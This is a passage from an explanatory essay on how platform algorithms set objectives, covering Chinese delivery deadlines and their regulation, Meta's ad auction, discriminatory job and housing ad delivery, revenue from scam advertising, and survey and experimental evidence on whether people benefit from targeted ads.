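
The day after Lai's article appeared, Ele.me announced an option for customers to say they were willing to wait longer. Chuang (2020), which published an English translation of the article, describes the choice as five or ten extra minutes. Many critics objected that Ele.me was making customers responsible for a problem it had created. The objection was reasonable, because Ele.me set the deadlines and could have lengthened them for everyone. Customers who ignored the option were not asking couriers to ride dangerously, and may not have known that five minutes mattered. If only one of five customers in a bundle agreed to wait, the courier would still have to rush for the other four.

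The option did have one merit as evidence, because customers stated their preference while ordering, when they knew how hungry they were. If most people agreed to wait, Ele.me would have reason to think its standard promise was shorter than customers needed, and could make the longer time the default.

### Longer deadlines

Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me also said it would not punish couriers with good records for late deliveries. These couriers presumably had few late orders, so they needed the protection least. Meituan promised eight minutes of flexible time per order. According to AASTOCKS's *美團(03690.HK)推五措施改進配送系統*, Meituan would also allow more time or stop taking orders in bad weather, and would not count lateness against couriers if it confirmed that weather or an accident had caused the delay.

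These measures limited the harm from the deadlines but did not add safety to the objective. Whether the eight minutes would last depends on how Meituan estimates delivery times. In the example above, adding eight minutes once would raise the deadline from 32 minutes to 40, but four rounds later it would be back at 32. If the company added eight minutes to every new estimate, the deadline would rise to 48 and couriers could obey the traffic rules.

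The government went further in July 2021, when China's market regulator, its internet regulator and five other bodies told platforms to set requirements for couriers with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the "strictest algorithm". The moderate algorithm was to balance several factors and relax the time limits. This guidance addressed the delivery-time target itself, but "moderate" is about as hard to measure as the "integrity" that New Mexico wanted from Meta. A broader regulation on recommendation algorithms, drafted the following month, required dispatch systems to protect workers' pay and rest in similarly general terms. Couriers had little chance to press for anything more precise, because police detained those who tried to organise strikes independently.

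The regulation did make Meituan and Ele.me describe their algorithms in a public registry. Meituan said it calculates four delivery time estimates and shows the longest on the order page. Ele.me said it does not use the minimum delivery time and lets couriers request more time in difficult conditions. An employee at one of the companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

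Meituan's use of the longest estimate comes closest of these measures to changing the objective. The dispatch software measures lateness against the promised time, so a longer promised time changes which deliveries count as late. It could also stop the feedback loop. In the example, the deadline would stop tightening if the longest estimate were at least four minutes above the average recorded time. If the gap were smaller, all four estimates could keep falling. The change would help couriers only if their own deadline moved with the time shown to the customer.

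A company can promise longer delivery times while trying to deliver faster. Liang and colleagues' 2024 paper still presented shorter average delivery times as a main achievement of Meituan's dispatch system. The two aims are compatible if better routes save the time, but confirming this would require Meituan to publish couriers' riding speeds or accident rates alongside its delivery times.

Hema, Alibaba's grocery chain, says in a public statement about its delivery algorithm, *盒马骑手配送算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, that it does not aim for the shortest delivery time. It says it allows more time when traffic controls, weather or terrain make a trip difficult, and gives new couriers easier deliveries. The dispatch software considers each courier's workload as well as time and distance. Without knowing how the software weights these factors, outsiders can't tell how much extra delivery time Hema would accept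 to avoid overloading a courier.

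## Meta's ad auction and its relevance score

Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue of nearly $201 billion in 2025, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), an announcement of a lawsuit over scam advertising. Meta knows who saw an advertisement and who clicked on it. Unlike a delivery platform, which has a record of late meals, it learns nothing from a person who never saw a job advertisement and may never find out that someone who clicked lost their savings.

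### How an advertisement wins

An advertiser gives Meta an advertisement, a budget, a description of the people who may see it, and a goal, such as views, clicks or sales. Each time Meta has a space to fill, it holds an auction among the advertisements whose chosen audience includes that user. The winner is the one with the highest "total value", according to Facebook documentation quoted by Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) in *Discrimination through optimization*. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula as:

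total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click, and the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take that action.

| | Advertiser A | Advertiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $4 | $10 |
| Estimated action rate | 3% | 1% |
| Bid × action rate | 12 cents | 10 cents |
| Total value if both have a quality of zero | 12 cents | 10 cents |
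| Total value if A's quality is −3 cents | 9 cents | 10 cents |

A wins the first auction with less than half of B's bid because the user is three times as likely to click on A as on B. In the second auction, A loses its lead because of its poor quality.

Meta assesses an ad's quality partly from user feedback, including whether people hide the ad. According to the agency Profitable Media, which cites Meta, the assessment also covers clickbait, "engagement bait" (begging for likes or comments) and what people find after they click. In the auction, platforms also avoid showing a user the same advertiser repeatedly in quick succession, and may spread a budget over the whole campaign. Ali and colleagues note that platforms document the details poorly.

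The first part of the formula, bid times action rate, is roughly what Meta can expect to earn from showing the advertisement, so a company that cared only about immediate revenue would also rank by it. Only the quality term can lead Meta to give up immediate revenue for the user's sake, so its size matters a great deal, as does the weight on satisfaction in YouTube's ranking.

### The case for relevance

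Ranking advertisements by response has advantages over selling each space to the highest bidder. Jon Loomer (2025), who trains advertisers, argues that if the highest bidder always won, those with "terrible ads and the most money would dominate", which would annoy users and make advertising cost more than it is worth. Users would also see more advertisements that hardly anyone responds to. These advantages don't show whether users want advertisements chosen by response.

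Relevance also lowers costs for advertisers whose ads get responses. To beat a rival ad worth 10 cents, an advertiser with a 1% action rate must bid just over $10 a click, while one with a 3% rate needs only about $3.34. A local bakery that appeals to its neighbours can therefore beat a national chain that doesn't, even with a lower bid. Facebook used to show advertisers a *relevance score* from 1 to 10, based on the positive and negative feedback it expected from their audience, and told them that a higher score meant cheaper delivery.

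Google ranks advertisements in a similar way. On its Display Network, which places them on other companies' websites and apps, it uses "bids, campaign goals, and quality score", according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*. Advertisers can choose to pay only when someone buys. Google then earns nothing from an advertisement that sells nothing, so it has its own reason to predict sales accurately. Google says this auction benefits advertisers, publishers and users. But its account, like Meta's, leaves out people who are harmed by advertisements they don't see.

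### Who sees a job advertisement

A small difference in predicted clicks can greatly change who sees an advertisement. Suppose an employer bids $2 a click to advertise a driving job, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click. The advertisement is worth 4 cents when the user is a man and 3 cents when the user is a woman. If the best competing advertisement is always worth 3.5 cents, Meta shows the job to every man and no women. In real auctions the competing advertisements vary in value, so the split would be less extreme.

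Ali and colleagues tested whether this happens on Facebook, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. To isolate the effect of content, they ran advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and for the same audience. The advertisements therefore faced the same competition, and any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook assessed the advertisements themselves.

Facebook reports an ad's audience by gender and region but not by race. The researchers therefore built a target audience from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They took only white voters from some regions, such as Raleigh–Durham, and only Black voters from others, such as Charlotte, so that the region where an ad was shown indicated the viewer's probable race.

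Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job adverts was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female, and the audience for taxi company adverts was 75% Black.

The audiences for housing advertisements ranged from about 51% to 73% Black users, with the highest share for luxury rentals and the lowest for cheap houses to buy. A plain advertisement linking to Google, run for comparison, reached an audience similar to that of the luxury rentals, so the unusual result was the low share for cheap houses. The researchers ran each housing advertisement again with the regions swapped, to rule out differences between local property markets. They did not do this for the job advertisements, so regional differences could explain part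 of the racial gap in those audiences, but not the gap between men and women.

Viewers' reactions can't explain all of this. In another experiment, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all American adults, the masculine pictures still reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for the feminine ones. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software had evidently classified them and predicted who would respond.

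Prices also affected who saw the ads. When the researchers varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% to under 45%. The likely reason is that other advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of those auctions. Facebook could therefore stop predicting relevance and still deliver a low-budget campaign mostly to men.

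Facebook had told ProPublica that the US housing department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system created discrimination. These experiments provided some evidence that it does, though the researchers tested only their own advertisements and can't say how large the gaps are in general. They don't object to all uneven delivery. Showing cosmetics mostly to women, for example, is unlikely to break any law, but American law forbids discrimination in marketing jobs, housing and credit.

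When Facebook shows women fewer advertisements for lumber jobs, a woman who wants such a job may never see one, and neither she nor the employer learns that she was left out. Women may be less interested in these jobs on average, which could explain the difference, but that doesn't help her. Facebook restricted advertisers' targeting options in 2019, but this doesn't solve the problem, because advertisers then get broader audiences and Facebook has more say over who sees each advertisement.

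### Matching the audience

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case within a week. Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement* reports that the department alleged Meta used information about sex and race to predict which advertisement was most relevant to each user. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to remove targeting options related to protected characteristics and build a *Variance Reduction System* for housing advertisements, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

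The system compares the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting, with the actual audience, which is everyone Meta has shown the advertisement. The goal is to make the mix of people in the actual audience closer to that in the eligible audience. If women make up half the eligible audience but only 35% of the actual audience, the gap is 15 percentage points. The agreed measures cover sex and estimated race or ethnicity, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

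To close a gap, the system has to change who wins some auctions. In the driving job example, adding slightly more than half a cent to the ad's total value whenever the user is a woman would be enough. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment to ride-hailing matches. But an audience split evenly between men and women would click 1.75% of the time instead of 2%, so the employer would get an eighth fewer clicks from the same number of views.

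An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, produced five reports on Meta's compliance between June 2023 and October 2024. The first found that Meta had met the agreed standards, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). When the two sides settled on the targets, the Justice Department announced that the agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

This is a rare case of a platform adding an omitted term to its system under legal pressure. It worked partly because the government could express fairness as a measurable gap, which New Mexico could not do with "integrity". But the agreed measures don't cover religion, disability or family status, though the government's complaint alleged discrimination on those grounds too. The system also takes the eligible audience as given, so if a landlord advertises only in a mostly white town, it can only match the ad's audience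 to that town's population. The settlement applied only to housing, though Ali and colleagues found wider gaps in job advertisements than in housing ones. Meta said in July 2023 that it planned to extend the system.

### How a scam can be relevant

A balanced audience is no benefit if the advertisement is a fraud. The first part of the formula doesn't depend on whether an advertisement is honest. A dishonest advertiser can attract more clicks by promising more, and can bid more because it doesn't have to deliver anything.

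Suppose a bank advertises a savings account and a criminal advertises a fake investment. One in twenty people who click on either ad goes on to pay. The bank makes $100 from each customer, and the criminal takes $500 from each victim.

| | Savings account | Fake investment |
|---|---|---|
| Income per click | $5 | $25 |
| Bid per click | $4 | $10 |
| Chance of a click | 1% | 2% |
| Bid × action rate | 4 cents | 20 cents |

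The bank can win only if its quality score is worth over 16 cents more than the criminal's. If Meta optimises for sales instead of clicks, it may even count each victim's payment as a success.

The quality term should help against obvious scams, because many people will hide or report them. But victims may take weeks to realise they were cheated, long after Meta has recorded their click as a positive response. Personalisation can make the problem worse. If the people who recognise a scam hide it, software that predicts responses will learn to show it to people who don't recognise it, and complaints will fall.

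In a November 2025 article, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents noting that users who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match users' interests. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces this article and several that followed.

For one of them, Horwitz paid to advertise a 10% weekly return, which compounds to over 14,000% a year. Meta's AI tool proposed ten variations, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income". Meta offered to test them all and spend the money on whichever performed best, but Horwitz declined. The original advertisement reached more than 20,000 users and brought over three dozen enquiries, which Horwitz answered by explaining that the offer was too good to be true.

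### Charging suspected fraudsters more

According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10.1% of that year's revenue. A narrower category, scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them a day. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it.

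Meta's software estimates the chance that each advertiser is a fraud, and automatically bans only those with a chance of at least 95%. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent and the estimates are accurate, about 90 of them are frauds, but the software bans none of them automatically. Just below the threshold, Meta leaves about 19 fraudulent advertisers running for every honest one it spares. Caution is reasonable because a mistaken ban can cut a small business off from its customers, but Meta could also ask suspected advertisers to prove who they are, which would harm honest ones much less.

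Meta instead made suspected fraudsters pay more. Under these "penalty bids", an advertiser below the threshold needs a higher bid to win the same auction. In the example above, suppose Meta subtracts 8 cents from the fake investment ad's total value of 20 cents, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next ad.

| Best honest rival | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 cents | Scam wins; Meta earns 10 cents | Scam wins; Meta earns 18 cents |
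| Worth 15 cents | Scam wins; Meta earns 15 cents | Honest rival wins; Meta earns 12 cents |

The penalty keeps scam advertisements from winning some auctions and earns Meta more when they win others. According to the documents, the result was fewer scam advertisements but more income from each. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in overall advertising revenue. If so, the penalty did some good and was not a way of making money. But Meta keeps the extra money scam advertisers pay, and the victims receive none of it.

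### The cost Meta would accept

Meta also limited what its staff could do about scams. According to a document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $3.5 billion over six months, so the limit was less than 4% of that, and it also had to cover honest advertisements blocked by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

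Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that stronger enforcement would have worked. Chinese companies can advertise on Facebook to people abroad, and in 2024 about 19% of Meta's revenue from them came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Other things may have changed in those months, but it is hard to explain the fall and quick rebound without the team.

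Checking advertisers' identities is another remedy. Meta estimated that verifying all of them would cost about $2 billion and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. In its tests in places where the law required verification, such as Taiwan, scam advertisements immediately fell by up to 29%. But advertisers blocked in Taiwan still had budgets, which the auction spent on users in other countries. Meta acknowledged in a document that the harm would move with the revenue. A country that acts alone can therefore protect its own users partly by shifting scam advertisements to users elsewhere.

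Meta has since expanded verification. Meta (2026) says it wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. It also says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The number removed doesn't show how many remained, and it can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts each time someone saw a scam advertisement.

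Stone also said that Meta fights scams because "people on our platforms don't want this content", and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall is encouraging, but reports are an imperfect measure of fraud, because some victims haven't noticed it yet and others may give up on reporting it. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent users messages.

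### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Santa Clara County in California sued Meta on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026) reports that the county relies partly on the leaked documents and accuses Meta of aiming scams at people who had clicked on similar ones before. The county also alleges that scams raise costs for honest businesses, which is plausible given how the auction sets prices. If an honest business's ad is worth 10 cents and the next best ad is worth 6, the business pays 6 cents. If a scam ad worth 9 cents joins the auction, the business pays 9 cents.

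On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam advertising. The state alleges in its complaint that Meta's targeting and "optimization systems" helped fraudsters find people likely to respond (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it ignored the full range of the company's work against scams (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The Consumer Federation of America and three users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency schemes have also sued.

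These cases may depend on how much of the harm Meta itself caused. In the Consumer Federation's case, the two sides disagree about whether Section 230 protects Meta, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). In an earlier discrimination case, Facebook argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues called this misleading, because their experiments showed Facebook choosing the audience. The same argument could apply to scam ads, because criminals write them but Meta's software picks out the people most likely to fall for them.

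On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies such as advertiser verification, easier reporting and sharing warnings with banks. Most of these would keep scam ads out of the auction or remove them sooner, but none would directly change how the auction scores the scam ads that enter it. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

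As in the Commission's case about addictive design, the fine could reach 6% of turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. According to a November 2024 document, six months' income from the riskiest scam advertisements, $3.5 billion, almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". A fine near the maximum would be larger than that income, but Meta would pay it only once, while the income could recur.

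Making Meta liable for its users' losses would have a more lasting effect. An internal analysis estimated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. The rules would also give Meta a reason to include users' losses in the auction. In the example, the advertiser behind the fake investment offers Meta at most 20 cents each time a user sees the ad, while users lose an average of 50 cents.

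## Do people want relevant advertisements?

Companies usually defend ad relevance by citing what people say they want. In a statement from Facebook (2019), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people "consistently tell us" that if they have to see advertisements, "they want them to be relevant". Facebook's Robert Sherman had told Canadian members of parliament much the same a year earlier (openparliament.ca, 2018), and neither named a survey.

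NAI's *Benefits of Tailored Advertising*, a web page by an American association of advertising technology companies, says that 88% of consumers prefer advertisements for things they are interested in. It attributes the figure to *The Free and Open Ad-Supported Internet* (2024), a survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group of more than 700 media, technology and advertising companies.

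### What the surveys asked

IAB asked about 1,500 Americans which type of online advertisement they would prefer "if you had a choice", and 88% chose advertisements for products or services they were interested in or shopping for. IAB contrasts these with "generic ads" but doesn't list the other answers people could choose.

The question doesn't mention personal data. An advertisement for running shoes on a website about running would fit the popular answer, even if the advertiser knew nothing about the reader. This is *contextual advertising*, which matches advertisements to the page. Yet IAB presented the result as a preference for "personalized ads", and IAB UK's *8 in 10 people would rather receive more ads than pay* (2024) rounded it up, saying that "90% of people prefer personalised ads".

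Other answers in the same survey support the industry better. Two-thirds of respondents said they would share data about their lifestyle and interests with trusted websites to get relevant advertisements. When IAB asked in an open question what worried people about data collection, only 1% mentioned ad targeting, while 37% mentioned crime, fraud or personal safety. But another 17% mentioned companies selling or sharing their data, which a lot of targeting depends on.

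*Americans Reject Tailored Advertising and Three Activities That Enable It* (Turow, King and colleagues, 2009) found nearly the opposite. In a nationally representative telephone survey, 66% of American adults said they did not want marketers to tailor advertisements to their interests. The researchers then described three ways of gathering data for tailoring: following people on the website they are visiting, on other websites, and offline, for example in shops. Between 73% and 86% rejected tailored advertisements based on these methods.

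Young adults were more open to tailoring at first, with 55% of those aged 18 to 24 against it. But 86% of this age group rejected it if it meant tracking them across other websites, and 90% if it meant tracking them offline. Even if the tracking were anonymous, 68% of all adults said they would definitely not allow it, and another 19% said they probably would not.

A more recent European survey falls between the two. The research firm Kantar Media questioned 10,500 people in 12 countries for IAB Europe (2025). Just over half agreed that they preferred relevant advertisements to random ones. Half thought that letting a website use some of their data was a fair exchange for free access, and 19% disagreed. Kantar then told people that advertisers pay more for personalised advertisements, which helps to keep services free. It asked how reasonable it was, "given what you now know", for companies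 to make users either pay or consent to personalised advertising. In response, 60% found it reasonable and 26% did not.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAB, United States, 2024 | Preferred type of advertisement | 88% chose products they are interested in or shopping for |
| Turow and colleagues, United States, 2009 | Tailored advertisements | 66% did not want them |
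| The same | Tailored advertisements, with the tracking described | 73–86% did not want them |
| IAB Europe, 12 countries, 2025 | Relevant or random advertisements | Just over 50% preferred relevant ones |
| The same | Paying or consenting, with the funding explained | 60% found it reasonable |

The two American surveys were conducted fifteen years apart, and attitudes may have changed. But their results don't necessarily conflict, because IAB asked people to choose between kinds of advertisement, while Turow and colleagues let them reject tailoring altogether. Someone who prefers advertisements for shoes to advertisements for lawnmowers can still object to a company tracking them online to decide which to show.

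Turow's questions were also incomplete. They described the tracking but did not ask whether people would rather pay for content, as ClickZ's *Two Thirds of U.S. Users Oppose Behaviorally Targeted Ads* pointed out. Turow replied that he was not calling for an end to behavioural advertising and was disputing only the industry's claim that users want it. His survey is a reasonable answer to that claim, but it can't show what people would give up to avoid tracking. IAB Europe's last question has the opposite fault, since it mentions the revenue but not the tracking.

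### One person, four answers

The same person could consistently give the industry's preferred answer to one question and its critics' preferred answer to another. Suppose, using invented values, that targeted advertisements are worth €1 a month more to a user than random ones, and that she would pay €3 a month to avoid being tracked. Suppose also that contextual advertisements are half as relevant as targeted ones, so they are worth 50 cents a month more to her than random ones.

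| Choice | Value of each option to her | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or random advertisements, with no mention of tracking | €1 or €0 | Relevant |
| Allow tracking or refuse it, at no charge | −€2 or €0 | Refuse |
| Consent to tracking or pay €10 for no advertisements | −€2 or −€10 | Consent |
| Tracking or contextual advertisements, both free | −€2 or €0.50 | Contextual |

The third row assumes that she has no objection to random advertisements, so removing them is worth nothing to her. A company could truthfully report that she prefers relevant advertisements and that she agreed to tracking, but she would still be €2.50 a month better off with the free contextual option, if anyone offered it.

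Apple's tracking prompt resembles the second row. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Before that, they could track users who hadn't found the setting that limited it. Refusing is free and takes one tap.

The effect on advertisers suggests that many people refused tracking. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026), a review of the evidence, cites a working paper by Aridor and colleagues that found click-through rates fell by 37% for advertisers that depended heavily on Facebook. The prompt could hardly have had such an effect if nearly everyone had allowed tracking. But "track" is an unattractive word, and Apple's standard wording doesn't mention relevant advertisements or free apps, so the refusals are open to the same objection as Turow's survey answers.

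In IAB Europe's survey, 54% of people said they tend to "accept all" on European cookie banners, which seems to show the reverse but is weak evidence of approval when accepting takes one click and refusing takes several. Moradi and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 European and American news websites, which found that government intervention reduced the use of designs that nudge people to accept. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports a more direct test, an experiment that randomly varies the banners people see so that differences in their choices can be traced to the design.

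Pay-or-consent offers, which Meta introduced in Europe in 2023, resemble the third row. A user's consent shows only that avoiding tracking is worth less to them than the subscription price, or that they can't afford the subscription. At €10 a month, someone who would pay at most €9 to avoid tracking makes the same choice as someone who enjoys targeted advertisements. Researchers can't distinguish between these two people from uptake at a single price, though varying the price at random would help.

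In IAB's survey, which offered a similar choice, 78% would rather see more advertisements and pay nothing, 17% would accept some advertisements and a small fee, and 5% would pay a high fee to see none. This is good evidence that people dislike paying, but it is no evidence about targeting, because none of the options specified how the advertisements would be chosen.

### Are targeted products a good deal?

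If people can't easily judge targeted advertising in a survey, researchers can examine the products it offers them. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) asked 487 Americans to visit randomly chosen websites on their own computers and copy the links from advertisements for physical products. This produced 1,169 usable products. For each one, research assistants searched Google for a competing product, and a computer picked a random product from another participant's advertisements. At least about a week later, participants rated all three kinds of product without being told which was which.

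Participants found the advertised products more relevant than the random ones but about as relevant as those from the search. On average, they found none of the three kinds very relevant and didn't intend to buy them. The advertisements introduced people to smaller, less familiar sellers. These sellers had slightly worse customer reviews, averaging 3.41 stars against 3.53, and more of them had an F, the lowest grade from the Better Business Bureau, which rates how companies handle complaints.

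Competing products from the search cost about 10% less than the advertised ones, but they may also have been worse. The researchers therefore looked at 609 advertised products that other sellers also offered. The advertised price was 7.75% below the average price on the first page of search results but 7.9% above the lowest. If a pair of headphones cost $50 on average, the advertisement would offer it for about $46 and the cheapest seller for about $43. According to the paper's abstract, advertisements come with higher prices for identical products, but this is true only for someone who looks for the cheapest offer. Someone who would otherwise buy from a random seller on the page saves money by clicking on the advertisement.

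In a second experiment with 493 people, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found that the advertised products were more relevant than random products because participants had already searched for them. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier searches, according to their 2024 slides. This suggests that much of the targeting reminds people of something they already want, which can be useful but saves them less effort than helping them discover something new. Jiang noted in *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"* that prices in the advertisements were on average 25% higher than in search results.

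The comparison with search is somewhat unfair to advertising. The research assistants took their search terms from the advertised product, so the advertisement had already supplied the idea. A person who had never heard of a cordless tyre pump would not search for one. The second experiment weakens this objection, since participants had often done the searching themselves. The experiments also covered only website advertisements viewed on desktop computers, and the researchers warn that the results may not extend to social media or phones. Meta knows more about its users than most websites do, and may match products to them better.

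### Facebook with and without advertisements

A much larger experiment took place on Facebook, which since 2013 has shown no advertisements in the feeds of a random 0.5% of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to measure how much advertisements reduce Facebook's value to its users. In spring 2022 they offered 53,083 people in 13 countries a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to deactivate their account for a month. They told participants that some of those who accepted would actually be paid to do so.

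The median user wanted $31.95 without advertisements and $31.04 with them. This difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with advertisements lowering the median value of Facebook by up to $3.06 a month or raising it by up to $1.25. The researchers reasonably conclude that any harm is small compared with the value of the service. But it might not be small compared with Facebook's income, which at the time averaged $3.18 per user per month worldwide, $5.12 in Europe, and $16.10 in the United States and Canada.

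Users with advertisements also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. By that measure, which platforms often rely on, advertisements make the product worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust the money valuations more. An advertisement can shorten a visit by sending someone to a shop they are glad to have found.

The experiment compared advertisements with no advertisements, so it can't show whether people benefit from targeting. The null result could mean that useful, well-targeted advertisements make up for annoying ones, or that people scroll past all of them. Facebook also recorded how both groups used the service, so a user who resented this data collection would have had the same reason to value Facebook less in either group.

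A median also hides large losses that fall on a few people. Suppose advertisements led one user in a hundred to lose $300 to fraud each month and did nothing to the other 99. The average loss would be $3 per user, but the median valuation would hardly move. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, and another did during the research. The random assignment and sample size still make the result credible, but outsiders could not have run this experiment without Meta.

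The Apple prompt is closer to a test of targeting, because it restricted tracking but left the advertisements in place. Moradi and colleagues cite a study by Bian and colleagues that found the change substantially reduced fraud complaints to American authorities. Criminals may have found it harder to target victims with advertisements. They may also have had less personal data to steal or buy, in which case the benefit came from reducing data collection rather than from changing which advertisements people saw.

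### From liking relevance to accepting the system

People can prefer relevant advertisements without accepting the system that selects them. They may also mean something different by "relevant" than the platform does. The people in IAB's survey meant products they were interested in or shopping for. Meta's auction uses the predicted chance that a person will respond, which can be high even for an advertisement for a fake investment. To connect the two meanings, a company would have to show that users are still glad, weeks later, that they saw the advertisements it rated as relevant.

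A preference for relevance also doesn't show that people accept the means of achieving it. Instead of tracking people, a platform could ask them about their interests or match advertisements to the page. If these methods worked nearly as well, a wish for relevance would be little reason to track people. Even if they worked much worse, people would still have to decide whether more relevant advertisements were worth giving up their data, and many don't know what they are giving up. Americans in the 2009 survey correctly answered an average of only 1.5 out of 5 questions about online privacy law, mostly because they believed the law forbade companies to sell their data. In IAB's *Striking the Balance on Consumer Privacy* (2025), more than 80% of respondents recognised the importance of a free internet and advertising's role in funding it, but only 40% knew they could see or delete the data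 that companies had collected.

Even a fully informed user can accept the system only for themselves, not for the women who never see a job advertisement or the people who lose money to a scam.

### What small firms and free services could lose

A better industry argument than the 88% figure is that people who refuse tracking may not realise they would lose services and products they value. NAI cites a study of advertising on Meta in which small businesses lost access to data about what people do outside Meta's apps. The cost of winning a customer rose 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, and it rose less for large businesses. A firm that makes $45 from each new customer would have to stop advertising, and its potential customers might never learn it exists. The finding that targeted advertisements feature lesser-known sellers supports this argument, though more of those sellers also had the lowest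 grade.

NAI also says that small businesses lost 39.4% of their revenue when they could no longer use tailored advertising. Moradi and colleagues, who discuss the same research on Apple's prompt, explain that this figure applies to the firms that depended most on Meta and represents missed growth rather than a fall in sales. Firms that could switch to other platforms did not lose revenue. Customers might gain if the affected firms were selling poor products at high prices, but nobody has established whether they were.

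The important question for free services is how much advertising income depends on tracking. When Google disabled *cookies* for a random group of users, publishers' average revenue fell by 52%. Cookies are small files that let advertisers recognise a browser. Other studies reviewed by Moradi and colleagues found losses of 24% and as little as 4%.

Tests on individual users can exaggerate the effect of a general ban. Suppose an advertiser has $100 to reach two readers and can track only one of them. It might spend $70 on the tracked reader and $30 on the other, which makes the untracked reader look 57% less valuable. If it could track neither, it might spend $50 on each, and publishers would still earn $100. Advertisers might instead spend less or move to television, so the example shows only that the 52% figure can't be taken as a forecast.

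The new privacy rules have had mixed effects on the supply of apps and free content. After Apple introduced its prompt, the number of apps in its store fell at first but later rose above its previous level. European news websites published about as much under the EU's data protection law as before. On YouTube, however, a ban on tracking viewers of children's videos led 42% of the channels that had made both children's and other videos to stop making children's videos. Parents may disagree about whether that was a loss.

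Acquisti is an author of both the review and the product experiments. He and his colleagues are openly sceptical of the industry's case, but they don't claim to have shown that consumers would be better off without targeting, and they call for research on the whole market. Meta could do part of this research by showing a random group of users advertisements chosen without data from outside its apps. It could then compare that group with other users on how much they think Facebook is worth, how often they regret their purchases, and how much they lose to fraud. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also recommend studying how the data used for targeting affects users. The group without advertisements shows that Meta can run such an experiment for years.
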